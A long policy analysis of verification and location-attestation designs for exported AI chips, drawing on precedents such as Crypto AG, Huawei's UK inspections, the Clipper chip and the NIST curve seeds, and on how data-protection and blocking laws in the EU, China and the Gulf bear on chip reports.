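At the other extreme, a quorum of states could set rules for every device. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the study, proposes giving signing keys to a few major states or blocs. A device would accept new rules only if all of them signed, so each could veto a change. Smaller states might share one key as a bloc, which would give a country like Malaysia some influence but no veto of its own. The quorum could instead decide by vote. If an update needed five votes out of seven,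 a state would have to hold three votes to block it alone.

This arrangement gives hosts a say in later changes, but it also creates a new way to cut them off. To keep devices current, each update would expire after perhaps three months, and a device that had not received a new one would lock. Under the study's proposal, a majority of the key holders could extend the existing version, so no single state could pressure the others by blocking an update. With three key holders, however, two could still together pressure the third.

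Involving several governments in a chip's operating licence could leave a host more or less exposed to a shutdown than a licence from Washington alone, depending on how many signatures the chip needed. If any one government could renew the licence, the chip would stop only if all of them refused, but if every government had to sign, any one of them could stop it.

The designers also considered ways to limit the rule-makers. A "baseline ruleset" would always permit small clusters or approved workloads, even after other permissions expired. A ratchet would allow rules to change only by becoming more permissive. A right to decline updates would give owners much the same protection, but then nobody could make them fix a security flaw. Petrie and colleagues think that using the devices only for verification, with no forced updates, would best preserve the spirit of the original vision. That version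 would address the fear that controls will later be widened better than a quorum would, and it would not add a way to switch off the chip.

### What is ready and what needs research

Baker and colleagues drew on published work and 18 expert interviews to identify six largely independent layers of verification:

1. security features built into AI chips;
2. devices that record data passing between chips;
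3. sensors that measure power draw and other physical signals;
4. whistleblower programmes;
5. interviews with staff;
6. national intelligence work.

They think the three layers that rely on people are the closest to ready. The technical layers will probably remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. This is a problem for the argument that design can settle the dispute, because a host that dislikes foreign observation would probably prefer a sealed processor to foreign interviews and espionage.

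The problems are worst inside the AI chips. The study cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and related security technologies. Chipmakers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices would be easier to secure and could work with existing chips, but the strongest versions would require changes to the surrounding networking hardware.

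Baker and colleagues considered a harder task than checking a chip's location. They considered rival states that might cheat on a treaty and whose chips the verifier might not trust. In the export case, the United States largely trusts NVIDIA, but the host has doubts.

Ansari's 2026 taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms on four levels of readiness. The ratings are based on Ansari's own reading of published work, not on a formal survey of experts.

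| Readiness | Mechanisms that bear on attestation |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Physical inspection; cloud companies' own records |
| Near-term | Software location checks; chip registries; attestation built on commercial hardware |
| Needs research | Private proofs about workloads; FlexHEG claims; attestation that can withstand a hostile state |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties sign |

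Some of this has already changed. NVIDIA now requires foreign neoclouds to use its location tool. Ansari's low rating for private workload proofs rests partly on an early-2025 report that confidential computing did not yet work across several GPUs. Blackwell chips can now protect the links between GPUs, but a large training run uses thousands of them.

FlexHEGs are much further away. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to leading chips would take 1 to 4 years, and that these chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. If NVIDIA began work in January 2027, the change would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034. Replacing the network card instead could be quicker, because another company might be able to make the new card and fit it to existing machines.

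Petrie and Aarne propose a development programme costing $10 million to $100 million. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million for a wider group of hardware mechanisms in 2025. Together, those sums come to between $6.1 million and $14.1 million, around the low end of the programme's proposed cost.

### Which objections each design answers

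The table compares each design with a chip that sends identifiable evidence and telemetry to NVIDIA. The comparison assumes that each design replaces those reports and works as intended.

| Design | Exposed work | Revealed capacity | Lack of consent | One-sidedness | Hidden functions | Cut-off | Later widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region-only answer | Removes | Reduces | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
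| Group signatures with monthly tags | Reduces | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Reduces | Untouched |
| Proof that a configuration meets a rule | Reduces | Reduces | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Verifier run by the host or a neutral body | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Untouched | Untouched | Reduces |
| Open-source reporting software | Reduces | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
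| Sealed processor, owner chooses what to prove | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Untouched | Reduces | Untouched | Reduces |
| Sealed processor, quorum sets the rules | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Can worsen | Reduces |

Group signatures help against a cut-off only if a chip needs a landmark's reply to keep running. They would prevent the landmark's owner from singling out one chip to ignore, but the owner could still refuse to answer any anonymous chip. Making the reporting software open source also helps, because others can check whether it accepts a stop command.

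Together, a region-only answer, a host-run verifier and open-source software would avoid exposing customers' work and reduce the other six objections, without requiring a new kind of chip. These changes might not alter any government's decision. The gains on consent and one-sidedness come from giving the host control of the verifier, which is a political concession by the exporter state. Ansari also argues that engineering alone cannot resolve the tensions over privacy and sovereignty.

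### A privacy promise from the same chip maker

The strongest technical objection is that NVIDIA controls both the chip's keys and its firmware. A host that suspects the company of secretly helping the US government has no reason to believe its promise that the firmware sends only a "yes". Baker and colleagues note that technology for protecting confidentiality is secure only on hardware and software that the verifier has other reasons to trust. The host also needs independent reasons to trust the chip and its firmware.

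Better cryptography would not solve this by itself. Suppose NVIDIA kept a copy of every chip's secret key. In a typical group-signature scheme with tags, it could match each tag to the chip that produced it. It could also hide data inside an ordinary signature. Common signature methods use a fresh random number for each signature, and anyone with the secret key can recover that number from the signature. Dishonest firmware could replace the random number with about 32 bytes of encrypted data, enough to report the chip's utilisation for every hour of the day. The host would see only a valid signature on the word "yes". Nothing suggests that NVIDIA does this, but a host could not rule it out by inspecting the traffic.

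A host can keep chips it only partly trusts on an isolated network, where a hidden function cannot send data out. Regular reporting would open a route out of that network. This weakens a reply NVIDIA could make, that anyone who runs sensitive work on its chips already trusts them with far more.

An independently made guarantee processor with its own keys could restore some of that protection, because the NVIDIA chip's signatures would never have to leave the building. The host and Washington would both have to trust the guarantee processor's manufacturer. According to Ansari, nobody had fabricated the FlexHEG design or tested it against physical attack as of April 2026.

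## Whether distrust of foreign hardware is warranted: Crypto AG, 5G and other precedents

A host that accepts a chip reporting only "yes" still has to trust the chip and its maker. Nobody has publicly shown that NVIDIA's chips contain backdoors, and the company denies that they do, so older products are the best guide to whether distrust is reasonable. Some were secretly made to work against their buyers, and at least one was suspected of this for decades before being cleared.

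### The cipher company that the CIA owned

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, which used them to encrypt the messages of their diplomats, soldiers and spies. From 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned the company. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), an investigation for *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF, revealed this using internal histories from both agencies.

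The company's founder, Boris Hagelin, had been helping American intelligence since 1951, when he agreed to sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved. In 1967 Crypto released the H-460, an electronic machine whose inner workings came entirely from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Three years later the CIA and the BND bought the company for about $5.75 million. According to the Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a reprint of the investigation, a Liechtenstein law firm hid the buyers behind shell companies. Only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's involvement.

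A cipher machine of this type generates a stream of apparently random characters, called the key, and adds it to the message. A second machine with the same settings generates the same key and subtracts it. The NSA's idea was a circuit whose key seemed endless but actually repeated after a fairly short interval. Simple algebra shows why repetition is dangerous. If the same stretch of key *k* encrypts two messages, *m₁* and *m₂*, an eavesdropper can subtract one encrypted text from the other:

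(m₁ + k) − (m₂ + k) = m₁ − m₂

The key cancels out, leaving the difference between two unencrypted texts, from which codebreakers can often recover both. The NSA's methods were presumably more elaborate, and they sometimes reduced months of work to seconds.

Crypto AG's machines did not send their keys to anyone, and the NSA still had to intercept each message, so a customer who monitored its own traffic would have seen only the encrypted messages it meant to send. A host would face the same difficulty with a chip that hid data inside a valid signature.

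Crypto made secure machines for friendly governments and weakened ones for everyone else. The Americans spied on NATO members too, including Spain, Greece, Turkey and Italy. In 1981 the biggest customers were Saudi Arabia, Iran and Italy. India, Pakistan and the Vatican also bought machines. At times Crypto's machines accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. The Soviet Union and China suspected that the company had ties to the West and never bought from it.

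### Warnings that nobody could confirm

Some people suspected Crypto more than 40 years before the investigation appeared. In 1977 its former head of research told the Swiss federal police that American and German intelligence owned the company and ordered it to weaken machines for export. According to GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services, the police then asked the army's signals office for help. The office did not get a suitable machine from a neighbouring country until 1982. A year later it could neither prove nor rule out manipulation, though it had found that the circuit did not match the user documentation.

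Two of Crypto's own engineers, Mengia Caflisch, who joined in 1978, and Jürg Spörndli, concluded that they could break one machine's cipher by comparing just 100 encrypted characters with the original text. This showed that the design was weak, but not that anyone had weakened it deliberately. The owners later recruited a Swedish mathematician, Kjell-Ove Widman, to create weaknesses that the usual statistical tests would miss and that the company could explain as mistakes if anyone found them.

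In 1982, after the Falklands War, Argentina suspected that Britain had read Argentine messages encrypted on Crypto AG machines. Widman, a Crypto AG mathematician, flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an outdated speech scrambler. He insisted that the company's main product was unbreakable, and Argentina kept buying from it.

Iran had been suspicious of its Crypto machines since 1986, when President Reagan's public remarks made clear that the United States was reading messages from Libya, which also used them. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto salesman who knew nothing about the operation, and held him for nine months. Crypto paid $1 million for his release, with money the BND secretly supplied. Bühler then took his suspicions to the Swiss press, and at least half a dozen countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran resumed buying almost immediately.

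The Swiss police questioned Bühler again in 1994, along with 20 other people connected with the company. Only two described any manipulation, and the police admitted in their final report in May 1995 that they had failed to identify the real owners. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known who the owners were since autumn 1993, but told the police it had no sign that foreign services were behind the company.

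The BND sold its share to the CIA in 1993 because it feared exposure. The CIA continued the operation until 2018, when it sold the company's assets. The Swiss delegation opened its inquiry two days after the *Post* published its investigation in February 2020. The delegation had no doubt that the CIA's history was authentic, though it found errors in the details about Switzerland. It concluded that Swiss intelligence had come to cooperate with the Americans and had itself used the weakened ciphers to read foreign messages. SecurityWeek reported that the delegation held the Swiss government partly responsible, even though ministers had learned of the arrangement only in late 2019.

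GPDel recommended that the Swiss government buy encryption only from Swiss-owned companies that develop and make their products in Switzerland. The history only partly supports this. Crypto made its machines in Switzerland and still sold weak ones, and another Swiss company supplied insecure equipment to the federal government. But all checks indicated that the machines Crypto sold to Swiss authorities were sound. The delegation attributed this partly to Swiss experts' ability to examine the machines and influence their design. That ability probably protected the authorities more than the supplier's nationality did.

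The Crypto AG case gives host states good reason not to rely on an AI chip supplier's denial. In 1994, Crypto's chief executive went on Swiss television and disputed accusations he knew to be true. The case also complicates the proposal to have a neutral body run the landmark servers or the verifier. Customers trusted Crypto partly because it was Swiss, so a verifier in a neutral country would have to show who owned it and let both sides inspect its systems.

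The comparison has limits. Governments sent encrypted messages over channels that the NSA could intercept, whereas an AI chip on an isolated network may send nothing outside the building. Selling weakened chips only to foreigners would also be harder. NVIDIA sells the same models in America, so a flaw in all of them would expose American companies and agencies. The company could in principle give some countries different firmware, but attestation would help reveal this. A Malaysian engineer could compare a chip's firmware hashes with those of a chip in Texas. Matching hashes would be good evidence that both chips ran the same firmware, provided the permanent start-up code reported the hashes accurately.

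### Ten years inside Huawei's code

Britain inspected equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, for hidden functions. In 2010 Huawei opened and funded a centre near Oxford where security-cleared staff examined the products it sold to British networks. From 2014 a board led by British security officials supervised the centre and published annual reports.

The centre first had to establish that it was reading the right code. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into the binary that runs on the equipment. If the translation gives a slightly different result each time, an inspector cannot tell whether a binary in the network came from the source code in the laboratory. According to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, demanded repeatable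 builds so that the two could be compared routinely. The inspectors also found that Huawei did not adequately control security-critical software from other suppliers.

The HCSEC Oversight Board grew less confident as it learned more. Its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2018 Annual Report* (2018) could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. The board's 2019 report found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). The board did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

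Huawei (2019) responded that the report confirmed its equipment had no backdoors. This overstates the report's findings, because the board was explaining the defects it had found and could not rule out others. Bad code also makes a backdoor easier to hide. Crypto AG's owners designed weaknesses to look like errors, and an inspector who finds hundreds of real errors will struggle to spot a planted one.

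IT World Canada pointed out that the board's 2020 report again gave only limited assurance and did not consider whether China could legally compel Huawei to help its intelligence services, a question that worried many politicians. Inspecting code cannot show what orders a company might receive later, and the question was also outside the board's job. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2020 Annual Report* (2020) disclaimed any direct role in matters of Huawei's wider corporate strategy.

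### Why Britain removed the equipment anyway

British ministers initially compromised, deciding in January 2020 to keep Huawei out of the sensitive core of the 5G network and limit it to 35% of the rest. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, notes that this encouraged other European governments to look for similar compromises.

In July 2020 the UK government reversed its decision and banned operators from buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of that year. It also told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The reversal followed a change in American export law, and the government did not announce the discovery of a backdoor. In May the US Commerce Department had restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology, so the company would have to redesign its products around other components. Technology Decisions' *UK fully bans Huawei from 5G*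 quotes the NCSC's conclusion that Britain could no longer be confident it could guarantee the security of future equipment affected by the rule. The government's *Legal notices issued to 35 UK operators* (2022) gave the same reason for making the removal legally binding.

The technical reason was probably not the only one, since the US government and many of the government's own members of parliament had been pressing for a ban, but it was reasonable. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) found that during 2020 Huawei had fixed many individual faults and made progress on matching binaries to source code, but that overall quality had not improved. A forced redesign would have given the inspectors new products to learn.

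A host could ask NVIDIA to fund a similar centre, and Britain's experience suggests that the centre would find real problems. But its findings would not be a lasting guarantee, because inspectors would have to examine every firmware update before operators installed it, and a change in the chip's design could make years of their work obsolete. The host would also find it harder than Britain did to act on a bad report, because buyers of advanced AI chips have no substitutes comparable to Ericsson and Nokia. Even with those two suppliers available, British ministers expected the ban to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

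### From the code to the country

Other governments put less effort into examining code. Australia excluded Huawei from 5G in 2018, mainly because of the risk that a foreign government could order a supplier to act against Australian law. The European Union's 5G "toolbox" of January 2020 advised member states to consider a supplier's ties to its home government and whether that country had democratic checks. Because the toolbox was voluntary, countries applied it unevenly. In 2023 the European Commission said that Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company, posed materially higher risks than other 5G suppliers.

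In January 2026 the Commission proposed making such restrictions compulsory by revising the EU's Cybersecurity Act. Once a list of high-risk suppliers was published, mobile operators would have 36 months to remove key components from those suppliers. The proposal also covered other critical sectors, including cloud computing and semiconductors.

A supplier cannot pass a test like this by writing good code or opening it to inspection. The measures are mainly a response to Chinese suppliers, and their attention to democratic checks should favour American ones. But American companies also have to obey their government, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it withdrew two models within hours of an order it disagreed with. A host that applied the European reasoning consistently would therefore have to consider what the US government could make NVIDIA do, even if it found nothing wrong with the chip.

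### The Clipper chip as a declared feature

Unlike the weaknesses in Crypto's machines, the American government's ability to decrypt calls made with the Clipper chip was public knowledge. The chip attached a short field to each call, which officials could use to recover the call's key after obtaining the two halves of that chip's master key from separate agencies. The flaw discovered in 1994 was that the checksum used to validate this field was only 16 bits long. A user could generate random fields until one passed, which took an average of at most about 2¹⁶ = 65,536 attempts, and then make calls that the government could not decrypt.

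Evasion was therefore easy for a determined user, while honest users would have remained exposed. The signatures in chip attestation are far harder to guess.

CSIS argues that Clipper damaged American companies' reputations and sales while European and Asian competitors advertised the privacy of their alternatives. It calls the parallels with the Chip Security Act "striking" but gives no figures for the lost business. Buyers could reject Clipper because they knew it gave the government access. Crypto AG hid such access from its customers, so they could not make that choice. If a host state is told what a chip reports, it can at least negotiate over it.

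### The unexplained seeds

Suspicion can also last for decades when nothing is wrong. In 2000 the American standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical structures used to make and check digital signatures. NVIDIA's chips sign their attestation reports with one of them, P-384. If somebody had secretly chosen a weak curve, they might be able to forge these reports.

A public recipe generates each curve from a "seed", an arbitrary 160-bit number. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the NSA supplied the seeds without explanation. The recipe scrambles the seed with a one-way function, so nobody could easily choose a curve first and then find a seed that produces it. But an agency that secretly knew how to break one curve in a billion could try about a billion seeds until one produced a curve it could break.

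There were grounds for suspecting the NSA over the NIST curves. Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the agency put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. According to the usual, more innocent story, Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician who died in 2023, made the curves' seeds from a joke about deserving a pay rise and then forgot the wording.

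In October 2026 researchers at Anthropic, working with the company's AI model Claude, found that the NIST elliptic curve seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator that someone had started from the computer's clock. The seed for P-384 was the 2,688th candidate after a start at 14:50:08 UTC on 30 August 1997. Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, confirmed the finding in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* by writing a separate program that reproduced the seeds.

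This leaves very little room for a deliberate choice. Suppose the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 as the starting time, and any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed:

63 million seconds × 16 ≈ 1 billion ≈ 2³⁰ choices

The best-known theory of how the NSA might have rigged the curves needed about 2⁷⁰ choices, roughly a trillion times as many. The allowance of 16 curves covers the fact that about half the seeds that should have qualified do not appear in the standard, which nobody has explained.

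Most specialists had already trusted the curves, so the affair is better evidence about public suspicion than about expert judgement. Still, the doubts lasted 26 years because the NSA had not explained how it chose a few numbers, although a short note in 2000 could have settled the matter. A chip maker could avoid some of this trouble by publishing its reporting code and the reasons for its design choices in a form that others can reproduce. It could not expect to dispel doubt as completely, because a chip contains billions of transistors and runs firmware that its maker can change, whereas a seed is a fixed public number that anyone can check.

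### What a host could check

A host that fears hidden functions might find a more private design harder to trust. An operator can read an ordinary list of firmware versions before sending it, but cannot interpret the long, random-looking numbers that group signatures and zero-knowledge proofs typically contain.

Some signature methods allow only one valid signature for each message and key, so dishonest firmware cannot hide data in the signature. NVIDIA's current signatures lack this property. Signing a plain report with a method that has it would give up the anonymity of a group signature, so a host might have to choose between hiding which chip replied and making sure the reply contains no hidden data.

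| What the host wants to know | Evidence that would help | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Does the chip run the code that inspectors read? | Repeatable builds and matching firmware hashes | The start-up code and the silicon |
| Do American customers get the same chip? | Comparison with chips bought in other countries | A dormant function present in every chip |
| Does the report contain hidden data? | A readable report with only one valid signature | Signals in the timing of replies |
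| Will the next update be safe? | Inspection before installation, with a right to decline | Security flaws that go unfixed in the meantime |
| Could a government order the maker to change the chip? | Published law and binding commitments | Whether that government keeps them |

The first four checks would be expensive, and a small country could hardly do them alone. Several host states could share a laboratory, much as Britain's operators relied on one centre.

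## Whether data laws block the reports

Even if a host's engineers are satisfied that a chip sends only what its maker describes, local law may forbid the operator to send it. Arguments about this often mix up three kinds of rule:

- A localisation duty requires a company to store certain data inside the country. It may still allow a copy to leave.
- A transfer rule lets personal data go abroad only on certain conditions, whoever receives it.
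- A blocking rule stops a company from answering a foreign court or agency unless a treaty or its own government allows it. It can apply even to data that concerns no individual.

Suppose a laboratory rents 8,192 chips from a German operator in Frankfurt, and each chip sends a daily report with five fields. The law treats these reports differently depending on whether they go to NVIDIA or BIS.

| Field | Is it personal data? | What else could restrict it |
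|---|---|---|
| Chip certificate | Only if someone can tie the chip to one person | Security rules, if many certificates together reveal national capacity |
| Firmware measurement | Almost never | Security rules, if the chips serve critical infrastructure |
| Network address and timing | Rarely, for a data-centre server | Security rules, if they help to locate a sensitive site |
| Utilisation record | Only if it traces one person's work | Trade-secret law and promises of confidentiality |
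| Customer identity | Yes for a person, no for a company's name | Promises of confidentiality |

The middle column is fairly accurate for the EU, China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, because all four define personal data by whether it can identify an individual.

### Whether a chip's number identifies anyone

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. It therefore covers the name and email address of the engineer who manages the account, but not the laboratory's name.

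The nearest precedent for the chip certificate is a 2023 case about the truck manufacturer Scania, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a vehicle identification number is not personal data in itself. According to Matheson's *CJEU considers whether Vehicle Identification Numbers constitute "Personal Data"*, the number becomes personal data for anyone who reasonably has the means to link it to a specific person. Unlike a truck, which may belong to a self-employed driver, a data-centre GPU nearly always belongs to a company. The chip's number could still identify a person if a single researcher rented the machine and the recipient could get the operator's records.

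A later case shows that the same data can be personal for the sender but not for the recipient. An EU banking agency had sent the consultancy Deloitte comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors, with codes in place of names. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that coded data is not necessarily personal for everyone who holds it, since the recipient may have no way to identify who wrote the comments. But the agency still had to tell those people where their comments were going, because that duty depends on what the agency knew when it collected them. A Frankfurt operator with an individual tenant could likewise have to tell the tenant about its report to BIS, even if the report was anonymous to BIS.

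The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, took up this approach in draft guidelines in July 2026. Under the draft, the same dataset can be personal for one party and anonymous for another, as Sidley notes in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The European Commission had proposed narrowing the legal definition of personal data, but the member states agreed in October to keep the existing one, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing definition applies for now.

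The Court of Justice held in 2016 that a website visitor's changing internet address can be personal data if the site has a lawful way to learn who the visitor was. The address in a chip report belongs to a server in a data centre, so it would identify a person only in unusual cases, such as when one named individual rents and controls the machine.

An operator with corporate customers could therefore keep most reports outside the GDPR by leaving out contacts' names. That would not address the laboratory's main worry, because the size of a training run is a company secret, not personal data.

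### When a foreign agency asks for personal data

If a report does contain personal data, Article 48 of the GDPR gives a foreign authority's order to disclose it legal force in the EU only if the order rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. The article leaves open other lawful grounds for sending the data, so it is not an absolute ban.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) set out a two-step test. The operator needs a legal basis for processing the data and a separate ground for sending it abroad, and the foreign request itself supplies neither. Daily chip reports would struggle on both steps:

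1. The operator can't rely on a contract as its legal basis for answering a foreign authority, and consent is usually inappropriate where the authority is using official powers. Nor can a company rely on its own legitimate interests to stockpile data for law enforcement if its business has no other need for it.
2. Without an agreement or other safeguards, the operator would have to use one of the exceptions for specific situations, which mainly suit occasional transfers. The Frankfurt site would send nearly 3 million reports a year (8,192 × 365).

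Sending personal data to NVIDIA is easier than sending it to BIS. Since 2023 the EU has accepted that American companies certified under the Data Privacy Framework protect personal data adequately. The framework does not cover BIS.

BIS could also send its request to an American parent company, which would then ask its European subsidiary for the data. The EDPB says Article 48 does not apply in that case, although the subsidiary must still meet the GDPR's ordinary conditions for a transfer.

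### Europe's rule for data about nobody

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, comes closer to protecting the laboratory's secrets. Article 32 covers any non-personal data that cloud providers hold in the EU. Providers must take adequate technical, organisational and legal measures to prevent foreign governments from accessing it when doing so would conflict with EU or national law.

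Such a conflict need not involve national security. The recitals, reproduced in Prighter's *International governmental access and transfer*, mention trade secrets and contractual promises of confidentiality. A utilisation record could fall into both categories if the operator had promised to keep its customers' activity private.

If BIS ordered the operator to hand over that record and no international agreement applied, the operator could comply only if three conditions were met:

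- American law must require the order to give reasons, be proportionate and be specific, for example by linking it to a particular suspect or offence.
- An American court or tribunal must be able to review the operator's objection.
- That court must have the power to take account of the interests that European law protects.

A standing order for daily data from every chip would probably fail the first condition, while a request about one missing shipment might pass. The second condition is a problem for BIS in either case, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action. Even when disclosure is lawful, the operator must provide only the minimum data permitted and normally has to warn the customer first.

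An operator that thinks a request might harm national security or defence must consult the national authority. Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) treats that authority's opinion as binding in *International governmental access to data*. A German ministry could therefore stop some disclosures that a commercial operator would rather make.

However, the agency also says that Article 32 does not restrict exchanges between companies. NVIDIA's monitoring service could therefore send telemetry out of Frankfurt without triggering the article, provided no government was asking for it. Once the data is in California, European law protects it much less. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center explains that the US CLOUD Act requires service providers to disclose data in their possession, custody or control when they receive lawful process. BIS also has its own powers to demand records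 from American exporters. A customer who worries about the US government therefore gains little from a rule that keeps data from BIS but lets it go to NVIDIA.

The Data Act may give more help to a laboratory that owns its chips. Another chapter covers "connected products", which collect data about their own use and can transmit it. The definition excludes products whose main function is to process data for somebody other than the user, so it probably excludes a GPU in a public cloud but may cover one that its owner uses. If it does, NVIDIA could use the chip's non-personal data only under a contract with the owner, and not to gain insights that could undermine the owner's commercial position. It could pass the data on only to fulfil that contract. NVIDIA could presumably require the reports in its terms of sale, so a buyer would still need some bargaining power to refuse them.

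Localisation is a minor issue in Europe. The EU already prohibits its member states from requiring non-personal data to stay within their borders, except on grounds of public security. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's comparison of legal texts (2025), the Commission's pending reform would move this prohibition into the Data Act. It would also extend Article 32 to other organisations, such as certain data brokers, but would leave a cloud operator's duties much the same.

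### China's approval rule

China's restrictions depend more on who receives the data than on what it contains. Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. The law defines data as any record of information, in electronic or other form, and makes no exception for trivial or anonymous records. China's Personal Information Protection Law has a matching rule for personal data.

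A Chinese operator would need approval to send BIS any of the sample report's five fields for enforcement. Removing the certificate, the utilisation record and the customer's name would not remove this requirement for the remaining fields. An operator might argue that a chip's reply to a location check is a new message and was never "stored" in China, but relying on that argument would carry considerable risk.

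It is less clear whether the law blocks reports to NVIDIA. NVIDIA is not a law-enforcement body, so Article 36 does not literally apply to it. But if the operator knew that NVIDIA passed every report to BIS, Chinese officials might well treat reporting to NVIDIA as reporting to BIS. The rule also depends on where the data is, so it would not normally protect a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia.

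Separate rules cover "important data", meaning data that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked or misused. Exporting it requires a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, even if the recipient is a private company. Operators of critical infrastructure must also store it in China. Since March 2024, companies have not had to apply for the assessment unless the authorities have told them, or announced publicly, that their data is important.

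One firmware hash would hardly qualify, but a year of utilisation records from a large national computing centre might, particularly if they name the customers. The authorities can decide this by designating the data, so a foreign supplier can't be sure that a type of report lawful this year will remain lawful.

### Saudi and Emirati rules, and the data embassy

Saudi Arabia and the UAE have general privacy laws broadly similar to the GDPR, which have little bearing on a report about a company's chips. The Saudi law allows personal data to leave the country for listed purposes, including meeting obligations under an agreement to which the Kingdom is a party. The transfer must not harm national security or the Kingdom's vital interests and must involve as little personal data as possible. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) counts three draft consultations related to the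 law this year, so the details may change.

Data localisation rules in both countries mostly cover particular kinds of records. Saudi cloud rules depend on how sensitive the customer's data is and are strictest for government data. The UAE has local-storage rules for health and banking records. A chip report contains no patient files or bank statements, but a line showing that an interior ministry rents 500 chips could be sensitive under secrecy laws.

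Neither country has a general blocking rule as broad as China's. The Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own data law, has a milder rule. A company there that receives an official request for personal data must check that the request is valid and proportionate and, where reasonably practicable, get written assurances about how the authority will treat the data.

Saudi Arabia has also proposed letting foreign law apply in data centres on its territory. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* says the draft centres on "sovereign data centers" that store and process foreign data under the legal protection of a foreign country. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) describes three proposed types, including a private hub that a guest country alone would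 operate. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* says the draft has not become law.

A data embassy would change which country's law governs the data, but the chip would still be in Saudi Arabia, and a location check would show it there. If the guest country were the United States, Saudi data law would presumably no longer block reports to BIS. If it were an EU country, that country's restrictions on foreign access to data might apply, and an operator could have more trouble reporting from the embassy than from an ordinary Saudi data centre.

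Analysts told Computer Weekly that the proposal could help Saudi Arabia obtain chips that American controls kept out. NVIDIA then announced a deal to ship 18,000 chips to a Saudi state-owned buyer before the law was in place, so the law was evidently not a precondition for the deal.

### A "yes" is still an answer

TechNet bases its sovereignty argument partly on many countries' strict laws about where companies may store and process data and who may access it. It warns that the Chip Security Act could provoke more such laws, including new localisation requirements. But it doesn't name any law that a location check would break.

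A chip that reports only "not in a barred country" would satisfy most of the existing laws TechNet has in mind. The report identifies nobody and contains none of the customer's data, and data localisation requirements would rarely cover it. The remaining problem is blocking rules, which vary considerably.

In China, the answer would still need approval if it went to a law-enforcement body. In the EU, a BIS order to provide the answer would be unenforceable without an international agreement, but the operator could probably choose to answer. As worded, Article 32 applies its three conditions only where complying risks a conflict with European or national law, and a bare "yes" reveals no trade secret. The German agency's summary is stricter and seems to require both that there be no conflict and that foreign safeguards be adequate, so a cautious operator in Frankfurt would ask first.

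A 1968 French blocking law forbids companies to give foreign authorities economic or technical information that could harm French sovereignty, security or essential economic interests. A single chip's "yes" report is unlikely to do that, but a running count of the country's advanced chips might. The EU's Blocking Statute is less relevant because it covers only a list of foreign laws, which mainly concern sanctions on Cuba and Iran.

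TechNet's prediction about future laws is harder to dismiss. A government that objects to any American check could ban even a one-word answer, and no change to the chip would avoid the ban.

### When the licence requires what local law forbids

Suppose BIS licenses 8,192 chips for a data centre in China on condition that the exporter obtains a monthly report, and the Chinese authorities refuse to approve the reports. The operator must break either Chinese law or its contract with the exporter. If no report arrives, the exporter is in breach of its licence.

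BIS can enforce the condition without a Chinese court by revoking the licence, refusing the next one or restricting the operator's access to American technology. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes due diligence by data centres as something the United States expects in exchange for controlled technology. Blocking laws were largely a response to foreign courts and regulators demanding documents, and they work less well against a supplier that can stop selling.

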